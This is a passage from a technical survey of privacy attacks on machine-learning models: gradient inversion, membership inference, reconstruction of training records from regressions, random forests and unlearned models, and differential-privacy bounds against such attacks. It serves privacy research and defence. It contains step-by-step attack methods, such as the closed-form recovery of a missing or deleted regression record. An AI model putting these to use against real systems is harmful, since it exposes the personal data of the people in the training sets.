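### Gradients shared in federated learning

In federated learning, clients send model updates to a central server, which can try to recover a client's picture by gradient inversion. The server starts with a picture of random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the picture until its gradient matches the one the client sent.

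The first successful attacks were on small, simple networks with smooth activation functions. Later experiments have not shown that vulnerability increases with size, although counting equations suggests that large networks should be easy to attack. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a gradient with 25 million coordinates provides more than 160 equations for each value.

One obstacle to reconstruction is batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals using their mean and variance. In inference mode, the network uses fixed running averages of these values. In training mode, it uses the values for the client's current batch, which the server doesn't see directly. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed that earlier attacks were impractical when clients trained in training mode.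 They then built an attack that could recover medical images from some high-risk clients, though it became less accurate as clients took more training steps before sending their updates.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, developed a stronger attack. With default settings, a client's new running average is 90% the old average and 10% the value for its batch. A server that knows both averages can solve for the batch value:

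batch value = (new average − 0.9 × old average)/0.1.

For instance, if the average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch value was 3.0. The attacker can then require the dummy picture to produce the same values inside the network.

The team tested this on several families of convolutional networks and transformers, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, resistance increased as the networks and training systems became more like those that companies deploy. The result depended on the type and position of normalisation layers, the design of the first layers, how well the image resolution matched the network's, and the training mode. Three object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, resisted the attacks in training mode. Only YOLOv8-nano, a compact model, became vulnerable when clients trained in inference mode.

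An attack may fail only because its search gets stuck, so Valadi and colleagues also tested whether the gradient match could guide a search to the true picture. They moved in small steps from noise to the true picture and checked whether each step improved the match more than random steps of the same size. For some networks, steps toward the true picture did no better than random ones, and for others they did only slightly better. With YOLOv8-nano, the match changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, so attacks using 32-bit arithmetic failed purely because of limited numerical precision.

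The study concludes that reconstruction is improbable for modern image networks, even when the client's update comes from a single picture. It assumes that the server follows the agreed procedure and has no generative model of the client's data. It does not cover servers that alter the model to increase leakage, or attacks that use more prior knowledge. Valadi and colleagues mention one attack of the second kind, which recovered 224 by 224 pixel pictures from vision transformers. Vision transformers were more vulnerable to it than convolutional networks.

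A Swedish project to predict readmissions after heart failure ended after the national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient data. The project used tables of patient data, so the results for image networks may not apply to it.

### Data, repetition and attacker effort

Comparisons between small and large models can mislead when the amount of data per parameter also changes, and even that ratio doesn't fully explain how well attacks work. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for a single pass over datasets of between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The attack's AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. The model probably took too few training steps on the smallest datasets to memorise much, while each text had less influence in the largest ones.

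Repeated passes over the same data increase leakage even when the total amount of training stays the same. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it. In another run, ten passes raised the AUC against the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after the later passes. Texts used near the end of training were also easier to identify than those used early on.

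Duplicates in training data act like extra passes over the repeated texts. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that removing them can cut memorisation by up to a factor of ten and also improves the model. Morris and colleagues took particular care to remove duplicates, because cutting web text into 64-token pieces would otherwise have left 1–2% of the pieces duplicated. With their largest datasets, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining extraction to the models' general ability. An experiment that leaves duplicates in the data may overstate how much a model remembers about a text that appears once.

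The attacker's effort can also change how much model size appears to matter. In the GPT-2 experiments by Morris and colleagues, the simple loss cut-off was already little better than guessing at seven training tokens per parameter. LiRA achieved an AUC of up to 0.699 at 20 tokens per parameter, where the simple attack should do even worse. The scores are not directly comparable, and the LiRA experiments used texts several times longer, which gives an attacker more evidence. Still, the stronger attack probably accounts for part of the difference.

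An attack that strong takes a lot of compute. Increasing the number of reference models from one to eight raised LiRA's AUC by 13.3%, and increasing it from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, but doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. Each reference model requires a complete training run, so an attacker may be able to train dozens for a small target but none for a very large one. The largest models may look safer in published tests partly because researchers can only attack them with weaker methods.

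An attacker can also combine weak evidence from many texts. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) scored individual paragraphs and pooled the scores over whole documents and collections. They found that membership inference works on large language models only when the attacker has several documents to test. A publisher could use this method to check whether a developer had trained on its archive, even if it couldn't tell reliably from any single article.

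## When do small models leak their training data?

Even a very small model can leak a training record if the attacker needs only a little information from the model. The threshold p ≈ dn applies to an attacker who has only the weights and wants the whole training set. Attacks can succeed on models with far fewer parameters if the attacker already knows the other records, has a short list of candidates, or can compare two versions of the model. Very small training sets and unusual records are also at risk, and standard privacy tests can miss these risks.

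### Solving for one missing record

Linear and logistic regression are among the smallest models in common use, with one weight per input value plus an intercept (a constant term). Balle and colleagues prove that an informed adversary can still recover the missing record exactly. The attack takes only some arithmetic, without the reconstructor networks they used against neural networks.

Training minimises the total loss, and at the minimum the gradients of all the records sum to zero. The target's gradient is therefore minus the sum of the others:

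∇ℓ(target; θ) = −Σ ∇ℓ(other record; θ).

The attacker can calculate everything on the right. In these models, a record's gradient is its input x multiplied by its error r, which is the model's prediction minus the true label. The attack has four steps:

1. Add up the gradients of the known records at the released weights and reverse the sign. The result is a vector v = r·x.
2. Read off r. The intercept acts as an extra input that equals 1 for every record, so the entry of v in that position is r itself.
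3. Divide v by r to get x.
4. Subtract r from the model's prediction for x to get the label.

For example, suppose a developer fits a line to three records by least squares and publishes it as 0.5 + 2.5 × input. The attacker knows two of the records, an input of 0 with label 1 and an input of 1 with label 2. The model's errors on these (prediction minus label) are −0.5 and 1. In a least-squares fit, the errors sum to zero, so the third error is −0.5. The errors multiplied by their inputs also sum to zero. The known records contribute 1 to that sum, so the missing record contributes −1, and its input is −1/−0.5 = 2. The model predicts 5.5 for that input, so the label is 5.5 + 0.5 = 6.

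The method also works if the developer penalises large weights, because the attacker can add the penalty's gradient to the sum. It requires training to reach the minimum, and it fails if the model fits the missing record perfectly, because r is then zero. It does not depend on overfitting, so a model that generalises well is just as exposed.

Comparing a logistic regression's parameter count with the size of its whole training set makes the model look safer than it is, as with Balle and colleagues' small neural networks. A logistic regression that separates two classes of MNIST digits has 785 weights, which provide 785 equations. However many other digits the developer used, the attacker has only 785 unknowns to find: 784 pixel values and one label.

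### Choosing from a list of candidates

An attacker may be able to pick a missing training record from a list of candidates instead of rebuilding it. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) describes such an attack. The attacker knows the other records and sees the noisy gradient from every step of DP-SGD. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and scores each candidate by how closely its clipped gradient lines up with the remainder. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest total score.

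Hayes and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and gave the attacker ten candidates. Widening the hidden layer to raise the number of parameters from 7,960 to 79,600 and then to 796,000 barely changed the attacker's success. Similar results for a CIFAR-10 network with 36.5 million parameters are weaker evidence about model size than the parameter count suggests, because the team trained only the last layer, which has about 6,400 parameters in the standard design.

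Choosing one of ten candidates takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and choosing one of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, compared with 6,272 bits in an uncompressed MNIST digit. Those 13.3 bits would be enough to identify a four-digit number plate in a photograph, an example Hayes and colleagues use to argue that an attacker may not care about most of the pixels. The smallest network, stored at 32 bits per parameter, has room for about 255,000 bits, so its capacity doesn't limit the attacker.

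The limit comes from the noise, which hides a record equally well in a model of any size. If every gradient has length C and the candidates' gradients are perpendicular to one another, the true candidate's expected score after T full-batch steps is √T/σ standard deviations above the others, regardless of the parameter count p. To stand out from m candidates, the true one needs a lead of roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which is about 2.1 for ten candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. A list a thousand times longer therefore only doubles the lead required.

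### Exact counts in decision trees

A decision tree classifies a record using a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines the results of many trees. One reason to publish these models is that people can easily inspect them. But scikit-learn, a popular software library, also stores how many training records of each class reached each point in a tree. These counts can reveal, for example, that the tree's training data contained three entries for reoffenders under 25 with no earlier offences.

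One tree in a random forest does not show how its entries match those in another. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) turned the counts from all the trees into constraints and used a general-purpose solver to find a dataset that satisfied them. They trained forests on 100 records at a time from criminal, census and credit data, with 15 to 22 yes-or-no attributes per record. When every tree used each record exactly once, the attack on the deepest forests recovered every attribute of every record. For 100 trees of unlimited depth, this took between 101 and 196 seconds on average.

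Many forests use bagging instead, training each tree on a random sample that can contain a record several times or not at all. The attack still recovered most of the data, but its error stopped falling as forests grew. On the credit data, the solver found no solution within five hours for four of the five largest forests.

The attacker in these experiments knew no training records, but the forests were not small compared with their data. A hundred records with 15 attributes contain only 1,500 yes-or-no values, while 100 trees of depth five can supply up to 6,400 class counts. Reconstruction also improved with more or deeper trees. The result shows that simple, readable models can leak their training data, but it fits the rule that more parameters make a whole dataset easier to recover.

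A single tree usually leaves more uncertainty about its training data than an ensemble does. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) represents what the tree reveals as a table of possible values for each record, and measures the attack's success by how much uncertainty remains. Joint training gives an attacker more information. *TimberStrike* (2025) describes an attack on boosted trees that organisations train one after another without pooling their data. A participant can estimate another participant's record counts and labels from that participant's first tree, then use later trees to narrow down the attribute values.

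Adding noise to a forest's leaf counts changes how leakage depends on model size. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on forests with Laplace noise on every leaf count. The table shows the share of attributes the attack got wrong on the criminal data, for trees of depth five. Random guessing gets 21% wrong.

| Trees | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 30 |
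|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| 30 | 27% | 25% | 7% |

More trees help the attacker at first, but all the trees share one privacy budget, so the noise on each count grows in proportion to the number of trees. At ε = 5, the noise scale is 0.2 for a single tree and 6 for 30 trees, while the average leaf holds only about three of the 100 records. Most forests that gave the attacker no advantage also predicted no better than always choosing the most common class. The exceptions were typically single trees and forests of 30 trees.

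The comparison with random guessing probably overstates the leakage about individuals, because a forest also reveals which attributes are common in the population. Differential privacy permits this, and random guessing does not use that information.

### Before and after a deletion

Releasing several models trained on the same data increases the risk further, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out. For example, if someone asks a company to delete their data, the company can retrain its model without that data and publish the new version. An attacker who has both versions may then be able to reconstruct the deleted record.

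Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show how this works for linear regression. Let θ be the weights before the deletion and θ′ the weights after it, and let x and y be the deleted input and label. At the minimum, Cθ = b, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over all the training records and b is the sum of xy. (A penalty on large weights adds a fixed term to C.) Deleting the record changes the equation to (C − xxᵀ)θ′ = b − xy. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

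C(θ − θ′) = (y − ⟨x, θ′⟩)x.

The right-hand side is a multiple of the deleted input, and the intercept again fixes the scale. The attacker does not need the other training records, because they enter the equation only through C, the matrix that describes how the input values vary together. The attacker can estimate C from a public sample of similar people.

The attack was almost perfect on models that predicted income from US census survey data. These models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, so they did not fit individual people closely. A strong membership inference attack on a single one of these models did little better than guessing. A developer who tested only for membership inference would have considered the model safe, even though one deletion request was enough to expose the person who made it.

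Bertran and colleagues also recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures from a classifier with about 40,000 parameters. For logistic regression and support vector machines (another type of linear classifier), the equation holds only approximately and the reconstructions were less exact. The earlier study *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) found that simple attacks with access to both models could tell deleted records from others.

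These results undermine the assumption that an attacker must know the rest of the dataset to isolate one record, because comparing the models from before and after a deletion removes most of the other records' influence. The same algebra suggests that deleting several records at once is a partial defence, since the difference between the models then gives only a weighted sum of the deleted records' inputs, which is harder to separate.

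### Very small datasets

A small training set leaves few unknowns even for an attacker who has none of the records. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, took pretrained image networks and trained new final layers on 10 to 40 pictures. Their attacker knows the training method and the number and kind of pictures, but not the random starting weights. These layers train so quickly that the attacker can build 2.56 million practice models.

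The table shows how often the attack produced a close match to a training picture. The attack's settings allow a 1% false-positive rate, meaning 1% of reconstructions would match a picture in an unrelated training set of the same size by chance.

| Pictures | 10 in training set | 40 in training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

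Assuming standard layer sizes, the face classifier has about 8,200 trained parameters, fewer than the 12,288 values in a single reconstructed picture. The attack can still work because the attacker learns what faces generally look like from their own collection, and needs the weights only for what distinguishes one face from another.

Developers often train on a small dataset for many epochs, but the effect on reconstruction is unclear. Training for more epochs made membership inference against language models easier, but it made reconstruction harder for Balle and colleagues' attacker. Maciazek and Allison found no significant difference between one epoch and 512.

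### Unusual records and misleading averages

The risk also varies greatly within a dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured the risk to each CIFAR-10 training picture separately, using 20,000 classifiers that were each trained on a random half of the pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the membership inference attack LiRA identified 4% of members across the dataset, but it identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time when that picture was in the training data.

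The most exposed pictures included a bird on a car, a boat on land and people labelled as trucks. A network cannot easily work out the labels of such pictures from the others, so it tends to get them right only if it trained on those pictures. Each picture of a boat on land would be less exposed if the training set contained enough others like it. The experiment did not compare model sizes, so it does not show how much a smaller network would protect these pictures.

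But a small model is not necessarily private. In another example from Aerni and colleagues, a hypothetical one-bit "model" outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training set and 0 if it is not. This completely exposes that person's membership, yet the model would look almost perfectly private by the usual measures. In a test on 50,000 records, the attacker's true-positive rate could exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points.

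Comparisons of model size can have the same problem. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) trained 44 networks of different widths and depths on each of two datasets. They calculated each network's stable rank, which estimates how many dimensions its weight matrices effectively use. In this experiment, stable rank mainly reflected the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of 0.87 with overall attack success but only 0.02 with success at a 0.1% false-positive rate. On a dataset of numerical tables, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.44. A smaller network may therefore leak less on average without being better protected against the attacker's most confident guesses.

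### Why a failed attack proves little

A developer who relies on a small model for privacy is using an empirical defence, which rests on observed attacks rather than a theorem. Aerni and colleagues examined five other empirical defences and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten, because some of the attacks were weak and others ignored how the defence worked. One defence, for instance, randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the order of its predicted labels, so an attack that uses only the labels can get around it.

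Testing the most exposed records can take far fewer than 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled pictures in the training data and, using only 64 models, closely reproduced the risk to the most exposed real picture. Averaging over even the 500 most exposed real pictures would have understated that risk, giving a detection rate of 63% instead of 99.9%.

Balle and colleagues' reconstruction attack failed on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ReLU units, but Hayes and colleagues report that their own attacks work equally well with all common activation functions. The earlier failure was a limitation of Balle and colleagues' method and the attacker they assumed. Hayes and colleagues' attacker has more information, including the gradients from every training step, so the two results do not conflict.

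### Do realistic attackers know the other records?

A real attacker will rarely know every training record but one, which seriously limits some of the attacks in these counterexamples. When Hayes and colleagues' attacker could not subtract the known gradients, its success fell slightly with four other records in the training set and dropped to the level of guessing with 128. The closed-form attack on regression also needs the other records, because without them its equations contain the unknown gradients of the whole dataset.

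The reply is weaker against the other attacks, whose attackers knew no training records. Random forests can expose data through exact counts, and deleting a record can expose it through the difference between the models before and after the deletion. Maciazek and Allison's attacker also lacked the random starting weights, which were essential in Balle and colleagues' experiments on larger datasets. A developer cannot always tell how much an attacker knows, since the attacker could be an insider or a partner who supplied most of the data.

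The reply is most convincing when a developer releases a single model that contains no exact counts and was trained on many ordinary records. Maciazek and Allison's success rates fell to about 5% or less when the training set grew from 10 pictures to 40. Adding noise is an alternative, but it lowers accuracy a lot when there are very few records. Using DP-SGD to cut the attack's success rate to 1.5% lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for 10 pictures and by slightly more than 10 points for 40.

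## Can a weak guarantee still rule out reconstruction?

A weak guarantee can still rule out reconstruction if the record holds much more information than the privacy budget allows to leak. A budget too large to hide whether a picture was in the training data can still prevent an attacker from rebuilding the picture. This protection runs out when the budget, ρ, is near d for a record of d independent values, or near 9 for a random four-digit code. The number of parameters, p, matters only through the budget, which rises with p when a developer keeps the amount of noise fixed.

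### One bit and thousands of bits

Membership is a yes-or-no question, so the answer reveals at most one bit. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture takes up 24,576 bits. By Bourne and Allison's method of adding up leakage, the private run that reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 could reveal at most about 1.8 bits per picture on average. This might be enough to settle membership, but it is a tiny fraction of the bits in a picture.

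Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, used the same contrast to argue for separate guarantees against reconstruction. At ε = 2, DP allows an attacker who starts from even odds to guess membership correctly 88% of the time. But if the secret is a number between 0 and 100, such as an age, their bound leaves an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of almost 20. (Their ε limits the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is a weaker condition than pure DP.)

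The bound shrinks exponentially as the privacy budget ρ grows. At ρ = 5, it guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.3% of a pixel's range, however many pixels the picture has. In its simplest form, it also covers only attackers whose guesses are right on average, which excludes attackers who favour typical pictures.

### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues defined reconstruction robustness to take account of what the attacker knows beforehand. Let π be a probability distribution that describes the attacker's beliefs about the missing record Z. A training algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every fixed set of other records,

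Pr[error(Z, R(model)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

This means that no attacker can reconstruct the missing record to within an error of η with probability greater than γ. The developer chooses how to measure the error and how small it must be to count as a success.

The starting point is κ, the best chance of success without seeing the model. For a random four-digit code, κ is 1/10,000. If training satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply this chance by at most e^ε. For ρ-zCDP, Balle and colleagues proved that

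γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²),

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). The quantity ln(1/κ) measures, in nats, how much the attacker still has to learn.

When a record has many dimensions, κ can be extremely small. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record of 3,072 values lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and that getting within 0.5 of it counts as a success. A blind guess succeeds with probability 0.5³⁰⁷², so ln(1/κ) is about 2,129. Even at ρ = 1,000, the formula limits the attacker's chance of success to about 10⁻⁹².

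Balle and colleagues also proved a converse, that an algorithm must satisfy DP if it resists exact reconstruction strongly enough even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to any two candidates. Membership inference and reconstruction therefore differ only in degree, according to how many candidates the attacker has left.

Hayes and colleagues tightened the bound for DP-SGD. Instead of going through ρ, they directly compared the noisy gradients that training produces with and without the target. They asked how likely an event can be with the target if its probability without the target is κ. For full-batch training, the answer is

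γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For random batches, they estimate the answer by simulation. At ρ = 5, the older formula allows an attacker to guess a four-digit code 53% of the time, while the tighter one allows 29%.

The new bound was tested on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with an attacker given ten candidate pictures. At ε = 10 and ε = 100, the older bound allowed the attacker to succeed every time, so it was useless. The new bound was close to the success rate of the best attack tested, which leaves little room for either a tighter bound or a stronger attack in that setting.

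### The transition at ρ ≈ d

These results show that a budget well below d can protect a record, but not that a budget well above d exposes it. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, a September 2026 paper by Max Cairney-Leeming, Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli, shows both for linear regression.

The first half holds for every ρ-zCDP algorithm and every attack, including attacks by an informed adversary. If x is the missing record and x̂ the reconstruction, then

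E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp(2(h − ρ)/d).

The left-hand side is the relative squared error, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an attacker who always answers with zeros. On the right, h is the differential entropy of the record, a measure of how uncertain its content is, after rescaling to an average squared length of d. The target must be independent of the other records. The proof has three steps:

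1. As the order α approaches 1, the zCDP condition limits the KL divergence between training runs with different targets to ρ. Averaged over possible targets, this means the model carries at most ρ nats of information about the record.
2. A reconstruction is calculated from the model and the other records, so it can't carry more information about the target than that.
3. If the reconstruction has an average squared error of D, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is at most (d/2)·ln(2πeD/d), the entropy of Gaussian noise with that error. The model must have supplied at least the difference between h and this amount. Since it supplied at most ρ, D can't be too small.

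For a record of d independent Gaussian values, the right-hand side simplifies to e^(−2ρ/d), which does not contain the parameter count p. The error is at least 98% at ρ = d/100, at least 82% at ρ = d/10, and at least 14% at ρ = d.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues attack a linear regression trained by output perturbation, in which the developer finds the weights that minimise a loss with a penalty on large weights, then adds Gaussian noise to them. An informed adversary can still add up the known records' gradients, as in the closed-form attack on regression, but the noise makes the resulting direction inexact. The adversary then scales this direction to the usual length of a record.

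Suppose that n is at least of order d, and that the penalty, the label noise and the limit on each record's influence have constant size. The missing record then contributes a vector with squared length proportional to d, and the noise contributes one with squared length proportional to d²/ρ. The relative squared error is therefore of order d/ρ, which is small when ρ is well above d. The sign is ambiguous, so the attacker may recover a photographic negative, but can look at both versions.

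The transition also appeared in experiments. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues trained private regressions to distinguish elephants from pandas in ImageNet pictures shrunk to various resolutions. The attack's error depended on ρ and d almost entirely through ρ/d, so the curves for different resolutions lay on top of one another when plotted against that ratio.

Real data often vary in far fewer than d directions. The paper proves that if all records lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the transition moves down to ρ ≈ s. The attack requires knowing the subspace, but an informed adversary can estimate it from the other records. With CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, the attack recovered each picture's component along the s strongest directions, and the error curves lined up when plotted against ρ/s. With only ten directions, the error stopped falling even at very large budgets, because those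 directions leave out much of a picture.

A privacy budget well below the effective dimension prevents accurate reconstruction for any model. A budget well above it removes this protection, but the successful attack covers only linear regression with output perturbation. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave DP-SGD and non-linear models to future work. They also suspect that the success of an attacker who lacks many of the other records would depend on the model's capacity, in line with the p ≈ dn threshold for reconstruction without privacy noise.

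### A picture, a code and the size of the model

The earlier budget table is based on 100,000 records, 1,000 full-batch steps and a noise vector of fixed length, which make ρ proportional to the model size p. The table below shows the most an informed adversary could achieve under the same budgets, with a model of 100 million parameters added. The membership and code columns are calculated with Hayes and colleagues' full-batch formula, and the picture column is calculated assuming 3,072 independent Gaussian values.

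| Parameters (p) | ρ | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate | Chance of guessing a four-digit code | Smallest possible error for a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁶ | 5 | 80% | 29% | 99.7% |
| 10⁸ | 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 72% |
| 10⁹ | 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 4% |

With a million parameters, the guarantee no longer hides whether an example was in the training data, but the picture is as safe as before. With 100 million, the picture still has substantial protection, but the code has none. Only the largest model has a privacy budget above d, and for that model the theorem no longer rules out a close copy.

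A random four-digit code holds ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, however many pixels surround it in a photograph. In this example, ρ passes 9.2 at about 1.8 million parameters and passes 3,072 at about 614 million. In general, ρ reaches d when

p = 2dn²α²/(TC²),

where α is again the length of the noise vector, T the number of steps and C the clipping norm.

Assuming that pixels are independent favours the developer most. If 300 numbers are enough for a recognisable version, as assumed earlier, the threshold would be about 300, which this example reaches at 60 million parameters. A large model can also have a small privacy budget. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, and its developers kept ε at 2 for each sequence by using far more data and computing.

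### What the bounds guarantee for real pictures

Bourne and Allison replace the assumption of independent pixels with measurements of real data. They combine the limit on leaked information with a lower bound on how uncertain the pictures are, which they estimate from a sample with 95% confidence. Rate-distortion theory, which relates a copy's accuracy to the number of bits used to describe it, then gives the smallest error any attacker could achieve. Since the limit on leaked information doesn't involve p, the result is the same for a network of any size.

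The result is a ratio of errors. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of an attacker who ignores the model and always guesses the average picture, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing from the model. At ε = 8, the guaranteed ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the CelebA faces and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

On CelebA, the ratio was still at least 0.51 at ε = 16. The classifier's accuracy there was 96.1%, one percentage point lower than that of the same model without privacy. Bourne and Allison also measured error with LPIPS, which compares pictures by features from a neural network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The guaranteed ratio was 0.59 by that measure.

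These ratios are much lower than the near-perfect protection that the independent-pixel formula would suggest at such budgets. Part of the difference is real, because much of the variation between photographs lies in a few broad features such as overall brightness, and a couple of bits about those features can noticeably reduce the error.

The rest comes from the method. To make the entropy calculation manageable, Bourne and Allison mix the pixel values, divide them into blocks and assume that the attacker could use all the leaked information on every block at once. In their tests on CelebA, this assumption lowered the guaranteed ratio by 0.10 to 0.33. The remaining steps of the rate-distortion argument lowered it by at most 0.03. On average, real attacks reconstructed pictures less accurately than the bound allows. They sometimes reconstructed individual pictures more accurately, which is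 possible because the bound covers only the average over the population.

### Rare secrets in language models

The same framework applies to secrets in text, because an attacker who wants a phone number has to learn a certain number of digits. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) compare an attack's probability of outputting a secret before and after the secret is added to the training data. For a ρ-zCDP algorithm, their limit is Balle and colleagues' formula with ln(1/κ) replaced by the length of the secret in nats.

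A random 16-digit number has 36.8 nats of entropy. At ρ = 5, the chance of producing it in one attempt rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷ (one in 2.4 million). Longer secrets leak more nats in total but a smaller share of their content, so they remain harder to guess. But if an attacker already knows the first twelve digits, only 9.2 nats remain, and the number is no better protected than a four-digit code.

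Stock and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with an invented credit card number added. Without privacy noise, the model completed the prompt with the right 16 digits 67% of the time. With noise multipliers between 0.3 and 0.5, the team repeated the number up to 280 times as often as ordinary records because the leakage was otherwise too small to measure. Even then, the attack never fully recovered the number.

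The privacy noise raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 38 to 45. On a much simpler language model, the measured leakage almost reached the theoretical limit, so the limit doesn't greatly overstate the possible leakage. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence because it covers only one way of prompting.

### Medical images at enormous budgets

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, tested much larger budgets, of a billion or more. They used radiology images (RadImageNet), photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000) and liver scans (MSD Liver). The table shows how well the models, all trained from scratch, performed. The scores for the first two datasets are correlations between predicted and true labels, and the liver scores measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines.

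| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Very large ε | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% (ε = 10¹²) | 71.8% |
| HAM10000 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% (ε = 10⁹) | 51.7% |
| Liver outline | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% (ε = 10⁹) | 91.6% |
| Tumour outline | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% (ε = 10⁹) | 28.4% |

On the two smaller datasets, conventional privacy budgets made the models far worse, while very large ones barely affected performance. The attacker was a malicious server in federated learning that could change the network and reduce each batch to a single image. It inserted a layer at the front and divided the gradient of that layer's weights by the gradient of its intercept. Without noise, this division returns the exact image. The attack recovered nearly every image when training had no privacy protection. At the very large budgets in the table, it recovered none closely enough to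 meet the required similarity.

The theoretical limits don't support this result. The bounds that Ziller and colleagues calculated allow an attacker with a list of candidates to succeed 100% of the time at these budgets. The ρ ≈ d transition doesn't support it either, because ρ nearly equals ε for Gaussian noise when ε is this large, and d is only about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack also rebuilt each picture from a single noisy gradient, so an attack that pooled many updates might do much better.

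Ziller and colleagues warn that their results don't justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets, since future attacks could come closer to the limits. They conclude only that a developer who would otherwise use no privacy noise should add a little. The experiments support that advice, because the noise stopped a powerful known attack while barely reducing the model's performance, but they don't show that the pictures are safe.

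### When the attacker sees only the final model

The standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees every noisy update. When a developer releases only the final weights, the danger may therefore also be lower than a large budget implies.

Hayes and colleagues compared an attacker who had every update with one who had only the final weights, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker with every update started to reconstruct MNIST digits well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, and CIFAR-10 pictures between 1,000 and 10,000. At large budgets, the attacker with only the final weights had errors orders of magnitude larger. Some of that gap may be due to a weaker method, since this attacker had to train a reconstructor network instead of working directly with gradients.

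For some convex losses, theorems confirm that hiding the updates helps. A simple case shows why. Suppose that the target pushes the weights in the same direction with length C at every full-batch step, noise with multiplier σ is added to every step, and a penalty on large weights then shrinks the weights by 1% before the next step. Old pushes fade, and so does old noise. The latest pushes all point the same way, but new noise keeps covering them. In the long run, the final weights have

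ρ = 199/(2σ²),

while the standard accounting gives T/(2σ²) for T steps. After 10,000 steps, the usual figure is about 50 times too high for someone who sees only the final model. Without the penalty, nothing fades, and the final weights reveal as much about this target as all the updates together. A convex loss is therefore not enough by itself. Something has to make training forget, such as curvature in the loss or a limit on the region that the weights can occupy.

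Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a small early difference can grow during training instead of fading. Maciazek and Allison call tight guarantees for neural networks in this setting an open problem. Experiments suggest that less noise is enough against an attacker who sees only the final weights, but a developer can't use those results to prove a smaller ε. Bourne and Allison describe their bound as conservative when the intermediate weights stay private.

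### When a membership test becomes a reconstruction attack

An attacker who can test any candidate for membership could try every possible record. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, the attacker chooses the data distribution so that all n training records come from a known list of n²/f candidates, where f is a small acceptable probability of failure. The attacker tests the whole list and keeps every candidate that the test flags.

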